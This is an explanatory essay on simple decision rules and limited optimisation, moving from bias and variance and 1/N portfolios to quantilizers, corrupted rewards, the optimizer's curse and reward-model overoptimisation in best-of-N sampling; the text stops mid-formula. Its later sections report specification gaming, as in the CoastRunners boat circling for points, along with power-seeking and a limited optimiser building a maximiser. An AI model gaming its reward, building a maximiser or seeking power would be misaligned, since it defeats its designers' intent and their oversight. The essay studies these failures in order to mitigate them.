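A prediction can go wrong because the method makes a false assumption, or because the data it learned from happened to be unusual. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Leaving aside noise that no method could predict,

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a delivery company wants to predict how long trips take on two roads. The true averages are 30 and 34 minutes, and individual trips have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. One method averages the past trips on each road separately, which makes no false assumption. The other assumes that the roads are equally fast and averages all the trips together. It predicts about 32 minutes for both roads, so it is off by about 2 minutes on each, but its average uses twice as much data.

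| Past trips per road | Error of separate averages | Error of a single average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| 20 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 |

The method that makes a false assumption predicts better with five trips on each road, and it remains better up to 12. Beyond that, the more flexible method of using separate averages predicts better, because there are then enough data to support its extra precision.

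Take-the-best benefits in the same way. Regression must estimate a weight for every cue while allowing for how the cues overlap. With few examples, those weights depend heavily on which examples are in the sample. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, and many samples will yield a similar order. It has more bias, because it ignores later cues that may matter, but usually less variance.

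In some environments, take-the-best has no extra bias. Suppose the correct weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so choosing by the first cue that separates the options always gives the same result as the full weighted sum. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1, later cues could overturn an earlier one, and the rule would sometimes be wrong even with perfect knowledge of the cue order.

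### Equal weights in a portfolio

The most famous evidence for simple rules comes from investment. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best balance of expected return and risk, given the average return of each asset and how the assets move together. Investors have to estimate these quantities from past returns. A much cruder rule, 1/N, splits the money equally among N assets. Artinger and colleagues point out that 1/N isn't satisficing, because it involves no search or aspiration level, but it bears on the wider claim that simple rules can beat optimising ones.

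In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the rule with 14 optimising models, including several designed to cope with estimation error, on seven sets of monthly returns. In the main tests, each model used the previous ten years of data to choose each month's portfolio. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on return relative to risk, on the value of the portfolio to a cautious investor, or on the amount of trading it required.

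One of their datasets divides large American companies by industry. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Markowitz's method would have had a ratio of 0.38 if it had been given the whole period's averages in advance. Using only past data, its ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for 1/N.

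For 25 assets, Markowitz's method needs estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 relationships between pairs. The averages are especially hard to estimate. If a share's annual return has a standard deviation of 20%, ten years of data give its average with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is as large as the return many investors hope for. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal calculated that with 25 assets, the method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat 1/N. With 50 assets, it would need about 6,000 months.

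Critics blamed the way the test used optimisation. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that no sensible investor would forecast returns from such short stretches of recent history. When they used longer histories or simple, plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios beat equal weights. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek objected in 2012 that the test made Markowitz's method aim for very high returns, which magnified its estimation errors and caused excessive trading. In their own tests, less aggressive versions beat equal weights.

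These objections weaken the case for 1/N more than they weaken the explanation for its success. The critics' portfolios did better partly because they relied less on noisy estimates of recent returns, as the theory of bias and variance predicts. The 1/N rule also depends on who picks the assets. An investor who splits money equally among nine oil companies and one bank has put 90% of it into oil.

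### Who knows which rule fits

Take-the-best does well in some environments and badly in others, so someone has to know which kind of environment the chooser is in. A chooser who knew enough about the environment to pick the right rule might know enough to optimise. This objection is a bigger problem for ecological rationality than for Simon's original proposal, because Simon didn't claim that his seller would beat an informed seller.

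Part of the answer is that picking a rule can require less knowledge than optimising. In the two-road example, the company can tell that five trips are too few for separate averages without knowing how long each road takes. It needs only a rough idea of how much travel times might differ between the roads and how much they vary from trip to trip. Similarly, used-car dealers in areas with more competitors cut prices sooner. They could have learned to do this by trial and error, without a theory of the market.

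Another answer, which Artinger and colleagues recommend, is to set up rival rules on one part of the data and compare their predictions on the rest. In one such comparison, a simple rule for identifying banks at risk of failure beat a standard statistical model. The rule, developed for the Bank of England, works through up to three questions in order. It immediately flags any bank whose leverage ratio is below 4.1%, however good its other figures are. A version in which experts chose the questions and statistics set the thresholds did even better.

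Contests have two weaknesses as an answer. Their results are a guide only if the future resembles the data, and a chooser under uncertainty can't count on that. When there are few cases, a method can also win by luck. The historian Allan Lichtman predicts that the party in power will lose an American presidential election if six or more of 13 yes-or-no statements are unfavourable to it. Artinger and colleagues reported in 2022 that this tally had been right in every election since 1984, but that was only ten elections. In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost.

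Another objection is that simple rules have often been compared with weak alternatives. Ordinary regression has no protection against small samples, but statisticians have long had methods that pull uncertain weights towards zero or towards one another. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and tallying are both extreme cases of a regression that starts from strong prior beliefs about the weights. In their tests, beliefs of intermediate strength, which reduced the influence of some information without discarding it, gave the best results. In other tests, simple rules matched or beat modern machine-learning methods, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The evidence supports using simple rules when data are scarce, but doesn't show that discarding information is better than giving it less weight.

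### Plans without a best version

The philosopher John Pollock argued in *Against Optimality* (2006) that a realistic planner shouldn't look for an optimal plan. His example was a rover exploring a largely unknown planet.

Decision theory usually compares single actions, but the value of an action often depends on what the agent does next. Driving a rover to a crater is worthwhile only if it then takes a sample, so the rover has to evaluate whole plans. But plans differ in how much they cover. A plan to sample one rock might be worth 3, and a plan to sample that rock and photograph a cliff might be worth 5. The second has a higher expected utility, but the rover doesn't have to choose between them, because it can carry out the first plan and add the photograph later.

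If the rover looked for the plan with the highest expected utility, it could nearly always improve a plan by adding another useful task. It would run out of tasks to add only when the plan covered everything the rover will ever do, in every situation it might meet. No realistic machine could construct that plan, let alone compare it with all the alternatives.

Pollock proposed that the planner keep a single master plan and improve it piece by piece. The planner adopts a new plan if adding it raises the expected utility of the master plan, after allowing for conflicts with what is already there. If the cliff is so far away that photographing it would drain the battery needed for sampling, the addition may make the master plan worse. The planner acts on the best master plan it has found when the time comes, and replaces parts of it if it finds something better. Unlike Simon's satisficing, this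 approach has no fixed standard at which the planner stops looking for improvements.

Pollock's argument is convincing as advice to a planner. It doesn't refute Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality, because that standard applies to the program and not to its plans. The best program for the rover's computer may well be one that improves a master plan without searching for the best plan.

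### Satisficing in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning have mostly studied satisficing through bandit problems, like the gambler's choice among slot machines that gave UCT its formula. A satisficing program looks for an option, or arm, whose average reward reaches a set level. This work has recently extended to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examine one such method, called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. It gives each arm the value

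(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level)

and picks the arm with the highest value. Suppose that after 100 trials the record is as follows.

| Arm | Trials | Average reward | Value if the level is 0.45 | Value if the level is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.5 | 0.030 | −0.12 |
| B | 30 | 0.4 | −0.015 | −0.09 |
| C | 10 | 0.3 | −0.015 | −0.04 |

With a level of 0.45, arm A is good enough and the program stays with it. With a level of 0.7, no arm is good enough, so the program tries C, the arm it has the least information about. The same formula therefore makes the program cautious when it is meeting its target and exploratory when it isn't.

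Shinriki and colleagues show that the rule has a nearly Bayesian form. Adding the aspiration level to every value leaves the choice unchanged and turns each value into an estimate of the arm's reward. The estimate is a weighted average of the aspiration level and the arm's observed average, with more weight on the observations if the arm has had a larger share of the trials. With a level of 0.7, the estimate for C is

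0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The aspiration level thus acts as a prior belief about every arm. This isn't strict Bayesian inference, because the prior's weight for one arm grows whenever the program tries another. The estimate for an abandoned arm therefore drifts back towards the aspiration level, even though the program keeps all its data.

In simulations with eight arms, Shinriki and colleagues measured regret, the total expected reward that a program loses by not always choosing the best arm. They first set the aspiration level halfway between the true averages of the two best arms. At this level, the method had less regret than SAT-UCB+, an earlier satisficing algorithm. But only the best arm could meet the level, so satisficing amounted to optimising, and whoever set the level already had to know the two best arms' true averages.

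Shinriki and colleagues also tried an aspiration level of 1, which the arms could practically never reach. With the level fixed there, the program kept exploring and its regret grew steadily. A version that lowered the level in response to the evidence had much less regret, and again did better than SAT-UCB+. This mechanism covers only the downward half of Simon's adjustment, since it never raises the level above its starting point. They have no proof that their way of lowering the level is optimal, and they tested it only on arms that pay 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities. Someone must still supply the initial level.

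## Limiting optimisation on purpose

A program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, kept circling a small lagoon to hit the same targets and lost every race. Its designers wanted it to win but rewarded it for points. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes several cases of this kind. In another, simulated creatures meant to evolve a fast walk grew large legs and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

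Correcting the measure works for a game, where the designers can watch what happens and try again, but is less reassuring when the first mistake may be irreversible. In an example from MIRI, a system that has to reduce cancer rates might do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A designer who foresaw this could add a term for other illnesses, but would then have to foresee the next loophole.

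Someone who favours maximising expected utility might instead have the program assign probabilities to what its utility function could be missing. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) accept that this would work in principle if the probabilities were good enough, but they doubt that they would be. A program that searches hard for the plan that looks best by its own probabilities may well find one whose faults those probabilities miss. Taylor proposes that the program optimise less and stay closer to actions people already trust.

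### Quantilizers

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as how often human drivers take each route, and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. It then picks at random from what it has kept, in proportion to the base probabilities. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, an action wholly inside the top fraction has the probability

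Q(a) = D(a) / q

The action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left, and actions below it get none.

Suppose a delivery program's scores reflect time and fuel but omit the danger to children from driving across a school playing field.

| Route | Score | How often drivers take it | How often a 0.2-quantilizer takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing field | 9 | 5% | 25% |
| Ferry | 6 | 10% | 50% |
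| Mountain road | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Valley road | 3 | 60% | 0% |

A maximiser would cross the field every time, while the quantilizer crosses it one time in four, still five times as often as the drivers. With q = 1, the quantilizer would copy the drivers exactly, and as q approaches 0, it comes to pick the best-scoring route that any driver ever takes.

### The limit on harm

A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This limit also applies to the boundary action, which gets at most D(a)/q. Let H(a) be the harm from action a that the scores leave out, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives

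Σ Q(a) × H(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × H(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The designers only need to know that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, scored from 1 to 1,000. The top-scoring action does harm of 1,000 and the others do none. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses at random among the top 100, so it picks the harmful action 1% of the time.

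| Strategy | Average score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 500.5 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 950.5 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 995.5 | 100 |
| Maximiser | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Here the quantilizers do as much harm as the bound allows, because the harmful action has the highest score. If that action were equally likely to have any rank, every strategy in the table would have an expected harm of 1, including the maximiser. Quantilizing therefore helps only when actions with high scores are more likely to cause hidden harm, as in CoastRunners.

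MIRI reports that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. A designer who has no idea which actions are harmful has to allow for all the harm coming from the action whose probability the program raises most relative to the base distribution. The only protection is to limit how much more likely the program can make any action. Under such a limit, a program gets the highest average score by making the best-scoring actions as likely as the limit permits, which is what a quantilizer does.

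The choice of q is harder to justify. Moving from the base distribution to a 0.1-quantilizer raises the average score by 450 points and the expected harm by 9. Moving from there to a 0.01-quantilizer raises the score by another 45 points and the harm by another 90. If score and harm were in the same units, the best q would be about 0.045, but the designers cannot calculate this because they measured only the score.

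Demski and Garrabrant describe a way to choose q based on an acceptable level of risk. If the base distribution's average error is c and the designers will accept an expected error of r, they should set q to c/r. But Demski and Garrabrant don't know how anyone would estimate c or choose r. They also warn that lowering q seems to improve performance as the risk builds up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A company whose competitors were using smaller values of q would have a strong incentive to lower its own.

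### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. Records of human behaviour are the natural source, but designers would probably have to train a model to imitate people, and the model would make mistakes. Suppose it gives 1% of its probability to actions that no person would take, and these score well. A 0.01-quantilizer might then choose only those actions. Actions that are safe for people may also be unsafe for a program. A trade that is harmless when one person makes it could crash a market if thousands of copies of a program made it at once.

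The base distribution also has to contain the actions the designers hope to find. If a brilliant plan has a probability of one in a billion under the base distribution, q has to be around one in a billion for the program to choose it reliably. The bound then offers almost no protection, because it permits a billion times the base level of harm.

A related objection is that a q-quantilizer resembles a maximiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. With q = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits, enough to name one plan from a list of 1,024. If the list is a random sample from the base distribution, its best plan will typically rank in about the top 1/1,024 of that distribution, the same range from which the quantilizer chooses. Safety researchers had already considered limiting a system's output and found it unsatisfactory, so one critic dismissed quantilizers as a failure.

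The two programs score similarly, but they are similarly safe only if the maximiser's list is drawn afresh from the base distribution for each decision, much as in best-of-N sampling. A maximiser that could choose any 10-bit message might choose the same harmful one every time, no matter how rarely a person would send it. Such a message could also be an instruction to run a much longer program.

### Repeated decisions

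A small risk in each decision adds up. Over 100 independent decisions, the 0.1-quantilizer in the example picks the harmful action at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

compared with about 0.10 for the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected total harm is still only ten times the base level. But if the harmful action were something that nobody could recover from, the probability of its ever happening would matter more than the total.

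The bound weakens if harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and each is in the top tenth at its step. Each becomes ten times as likely, so the whole sequence becomes a thousand times as likely. The program could avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, so that no sequence could become more than ten times as likely. However, if a plan had 100 steps and the designers divided that factor of ten evenly among them, each choice could become at most 2.3% more likely than under the base distribution, and the program would behave almost exactly like the people it imitated.

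A less wasteful approach is possible if harm depends on the states the program visits and simply adds up over time. The program compares how much time a policy spends in each state with how much a trusted reference policy spends there. It discounts later states as usual. The program then chooses the policy π with the highest value of

average reward of π − η × (largest ratio of π's time in a state to the reference policy's)

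where η is the most hidden harm that the reference policy could be doing on average. In the worst case, all that harm happens in the state whose share of time the new policy has increased the most.

For example, suppose human drivers earn an average reward of 3, spend 1% of their time on the mountain road, and do hidden harm of at most 0.1 on average.

| Policy | Average reward | Time on the mountain road | Guaranteed value |
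|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the drivers | 3 | 1% | 3 − 1 × 0.1 = 2.9 |
| Use the road a little more | 4 | 5% | 4 − 5 × 0.1 = 3.5 |
| Use the road half the time | 5 | 50% | 5 − 50 × 0.1 = 0 |

The second policy is the best of the three by this measure, and the best of all possible policies by it is called quantilal. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that a program can find one exactly in polynomial time, so this kind of caution is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose at random.

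The number of states can be extremely large, which is a common problem with such methods. The method also misses harm that depends on the order of events unless each state includes a record of past events, which multiplies the number of states further.

### When the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that whatever the utility function omits can only be bad. Carey examines what happens without this assumption. He divides an action's true value into the explicit reward U, which the program can see, and an implicit reward I, which it can't:

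true value = U(a) + I(a)

He assumes that the implicit part, I, lowers the true value of the human demonstrations by at most k on average. If I is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. This is Taylor's bound in a different form.

If the implicit part can also be good, by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q, which is 9c when q = 0.1. This is because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. For example, half the things that drivers do might have hidden benefits and the other half hidden harms, for an average of zero, and the program might select only from the harmful half.

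The guarantee is no longer useful if hidden benefits have no limit. One enormously beneficial action outside the top fraction could keep the drivers' average acceptable even if every action inside that fraction did as much harm as possible. The quantilizer would then do as much harm as a maximiser and earn a lower explicit reward.

| What the program can't see | Strategy with the best guarantee |
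|---|---|
| Limited benefits, unlimited harms | Quantilizing |
| Unlimited benefits, limited harms | Either maximising or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited benefits and harms | Imitating |

The first row may fit a narrow task in which people already avoid the worst mistakes and unexpected gains are limited. It is less plausible for a system that acts widely in the world, where small actions can have very large effects, good or bad.

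Engineers often combine imitation with maximisation in a simpler way, by rewarding a program partly for its score and partly for resembling people. Carey points out that such a program can still settle on a single action. In the example of 1,000 actions, that action would be 1,000 times more likely than under the base distribution. If the actions form a continuous range, the possible harm has no limit.

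### Tests on three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading rewards.

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible. The program's reward was for being far to the right, and the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. Carey played the game by hand to produce 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to keep moving forward without falling. The reward was for leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Carey and a student volunteer produced 3,835 demonstrations.
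- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's own score, but the designer was supposed to dislike the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely. The maximiser used the trick. The demonstrations were 380 games from a public dataset.

To build each quantilizer, Carey kept the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest explicit reward and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a program that maximised the explicit reward.

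The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks by the true standard. This was a fairly easy test, because Carey chose rewards he expected a maximiser to exploit. Imitation is a better comparison, since it needs no reward function. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01, which learned from about 38 demonstrations, clearly beat imitation. The Hopper quantilizers with larger q were not much better than imitation, and the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

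The results don't follow the theory closely. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because there the trick could only lower the true value, but quantilizing worked best in Hopper. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't even consistently raise the explicit reward, so the networks had evidently not learned to play like the best games in the dataset. The theory describes an exact quantilizer with full knowledge of the base distribution, whereas these networks were approximations trained on only a sample of it.

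### Faulty rewards

A program can also have the right goal but faulty information about whether it is achieving it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the false reward is the one for being in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

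They then assume that corrupt states are rare and good states are common. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a random state whose observed reward reaches a threshold and stays there. Unlike Taylor's quantilizer, the agent uses a fixed threshold instead of a fixed fraction.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of them is corrupt, and the true rewards are at least as high as if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.968, about 32 states qualify. In the worst case, one of these is the corrupt state and is really worth 0, so the expected true reward is at least

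(31/32) × 0.968 ≈ 0.94

The agent therefore loses at most about 0.06 per step. An agent that maximises the observed reward can lose almost 1, and so can one that uses Bayesian reasoning to work out which rewards are corrupt. A higher threshold would admit better states but fewer of them, so the agent would be more likely to choose the corrupt one.

Everitt and colleagues compare choosing at random with shuffling the input to Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but very slow on certain inputs. Programmers shuffle the input so that nobody can reliably supply a bad one. Random choice similarly prevents the agent from going straight to the one state where a fault has made the reward look best.

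The random choice has to be among states rather than actions. The random actions that many learning programs already take now and then don't give the same protection. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, a program that picks actions at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks at random between the two states ends up there half the time.

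Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, one or more goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared their agent with Q-learning, a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with a softmax version that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps.

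| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agents did better in every case, but individual runs varied widely, because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed there. With one goal tile, only the goal and the corrupt tile score above any of the three thresholds, so all three agents should have averaged about 0.45. Their averages differed, presumably because of how the agents learned the value of each tile.

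Most tasks don't let a program earn its reward by staying in one place. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent, which chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states. They call it impractical because it must estimate the value of every possible policy. They are more optimistic about cases like CoastRunners, where circling earned only about 20% more points than winning. By giving up about that much reward, a quantilizer could choose from a large range of winning strategies.

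### What a quantilizer might build

A program that limits its own optimisation might still create another program that doesn't. This is a familiar objection to satisficing, since building a maximiser can be a very effective way to reach an aspiration level. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is less likely to do this if delegating to a maximiser is rare in its base distribution. If the base distribution is human behaviour, and people would build and run a maximiser in one in a million cases, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so in at most one in 10,000.

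This reply is stronger for a program that drives a van than for one that writes software, because software engineers often build optimisers. Once a quantilizer has built a maximiser, the bound no longer limits what the new program does. Demski and Garrabrant make the related point that nothing in particular leads a quantilizer to keep its own rule when it improves itself or designs a successor.

MIRI also hopes that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize resources if people rarely do so, but the power-seeking result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also applies to quantilizers.

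### Aiming at a target

Designers can also drop the ranking of actions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims to bring certain expected totals within a target range. A shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. It gets no credit for buying eleven, and doesn't have to convert fruit and money into a single utility.

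The agent needs a model of its environment, which must be finite and never return to an earlier state. It first works out which expected totals are achievable, then passes the target forward from step to step. Suppose the target is an expected total of 5. Action A can lead to anything from 0 to 4, depending on what the agent does afterwards, and action B to anything from 6 to 10. Neither can meet the target alone, so the agent might choose each with probability 0.5 and aim for 3 after A or 7 after B:

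0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5

If it picks B, it is equally likely to reach a state where it can achieve 4 to 8 or one where it can achieve 8 to 12, so the average it can achieve ranges from 6 to 10. Its new target of 7 is a quarter of the way up that range, so it aims a quarter of the way up the range in whichever state it reaches, which is 5 in the first and 9 in the second. These average 7, so the original target still holds.

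With several totals, the ranges become many-cornered shapes that take a lot of computation to find. Dima and colleagues approximate these shapes using one more reference policy than there are totals. For two totals, the three reference policies mark the corners of a triangle, and the agent can achieve any point inside it by mixing the policies. Preparation time is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. The agent can then choose each action without going through all the states again.

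Many policies will usually meet the same target, and the agent can choose among them by separate safety criteria that favour more conservative behaviour. A quantilizer, by contrast, chooses at random from its top fraction. Decision transformers, a kind of neural network, can also aim for a target, but that target is a single number, the total reward, which can't express a task with several requirements.

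The guarantee covers only the average outcome, so an agent with a target of ten apples could buy none half the time and twenty the other half. Requiring exactly ten with certainty would turn the task back into maximisation, because the agent would then maximise its probability of success. The designers therefore have to tolerate some failures. Like a utility function, a target can also omit something important. If the shopping agent were able to steal ten apples, doing so would meet its target at no expense, and only the safety criteria could rule this out. Dima and colleagues describe those criteria as heuristics, so the proof that the agent meets its target doesn't show that it does so safely.

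## Whether more search helps when the scoring is imperfect

Quantilizers and target-seeking agents give up some optimisation because a program's scores may be wrong. Whether this is wise depends on how the errors affect the program's choice as it compares more options. A search through a thousand options is more likely than a search through ten to include an excellent one, but also more likely to include one that the program badly overrates.

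### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

Suppose every option is truly worth 0 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

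| Options compared | Average of the highest estimate | True value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

When the options have equal true values, more search only increases the disappointment, which is the amount by which the decision-maker overestimates the chosen option's value. The disappointment is smaller when the true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values. With a spacing of 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. With a spacing of 3, these figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a spacing of 1 because of a simulation error.

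*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse lies in the inflated estimate and doesn't mean the choice was bad. To see the difference, suppose the true values are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are as before.

| Options compared | Average estimate of the chosen option | Its average true value |
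|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The program overestimates its choice by a factor of two every time, but it still does better by searching more.

Inflated estimates can lead to bad choices in a decision tree, where a program uses the estimated value of a later choice to make an earlier one. Suppose one road leads to a depot worth 1 for certain. Another leads to a junction with ten onward routes, all truly worth 0, but the program's estimates of their values have a standard deviation of 1. Rolling back assigns the junction the highest of the ten estimates, which averages 1.54, so the program will usually take the worse road.

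### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision-maker starts with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, and moves each estimate towards it. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error has standard deviation σ, the adjusted value is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

In the last table, τ and σ are both 1, so the program should halve every estimate. This removes the disappointment exactly but doesn't change the choice, because the estimates stay in the same order.

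The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5, and option B has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2. The adjusted values are

A: 1 / (1 + 0.25) × 3 = 2.4

B: 1 / (1 + 4) × 4 = 0.8

A search that shrinks its estimates picks A, while one that uses them unadjusted picks B. This is a strong defence of maximising expected utility, because a program that used all its information correctly would shrink the estimates.

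The reply depends on the prior. If the program wrongly believed that options varied with a standard deviation of 10, it would adjust A to 2.99 and B to 3.85, and would pick B after all. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic for poorly understood options. His example is GiveWell's estimate for treating light worm infections, which it extrapolated from a study in an area with much heavier ones. The correction requires a figure for how reliable such an estimate is, and he doubts that anyone can give one. One critic replied that it is equally hard to show that any particular prior is wrong. The analyst prefers options that look good under several models, but the critic noted that choosing this way has its own version of the curse.

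When there are many similar decisions, a hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate the prior, which is the spread of true values, from all the options together. Companies that run thousands of online experiments can do this, and they tend to overestimate the benefit of the winning changes. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a shrinkage method tested at Meta reduced this bias more than existing methods did, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A program considering an unprecedented plan has no similar decisions from which to estimate a prior.

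### Rare, large errors

So far, the errors have been normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Now suppose that a program scores 99.9% of options perfectly, and that the true values of these options have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 0.1% are worth 0, but a fault gives them a score of 10.

| Options compared | Chance that none has a false score | Average true value of the choice |
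|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Almost none | 0.00 |

This is over-optimisation, where the program selects so strongly for high scores that the results get worse by the true standard. With 10,000 options, it does no better than choosing at random, even though its scores are right 999 times in 1,000.

Shrinking the scores helps only if the program has the right model of its errors. A program that modelled the fault would ignore any score of 10. One that modelled the errors as normally distributed, with the same average size, would shrink the 10 to about 9.1 and still choose that option.

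Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso generalised this in a 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of true quality and very large ones are rare enough, stronger optimisation keeps improving the true result. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning large ones are much more common, a program can get an arbitrarily high score without doing any better than before optimising. They found no sign of heavy tails in the publicly available language scoring models they tested. The declines other researchers have measured may therefore have another cause, such as errors that are more common among unusual answers.

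### Best-of-N sampling

Most of those measurements concern best-of-N, a simple search that developers use with language models. The model writes N answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model has usually learned from people's preferences between answers, so its score is a proxy.

Researchers measure how far this selection moves from the model's ordinary behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that Ortega and colleagues use to charge for departures from a default. Let u be the fraction of ordinary answers that a given answer outscores. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. The average logarithm of this density is the divergence:

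KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If answers can tie, the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 for N = 10 to 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. However, it is an average, and a rare answer can become almost N times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit of N times.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge so many answers would have been impractical, so they used a large reward model as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these as proxies. As N increased, the proxy score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the true score closely followed

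d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxies, and those trained on more data, did better.

By this formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at N = 100, the program would have to draw about 5 million answers before the whole gain in true score was lost. Over-optimisation in best-of-N can therefore be slow, at least where the formula holds. But the true standard was also a model, so its scores may not have reflected faults that a person would have noticed.

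### Why the peak exists

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, they prove that the shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most

C/N + √(N × ε²)

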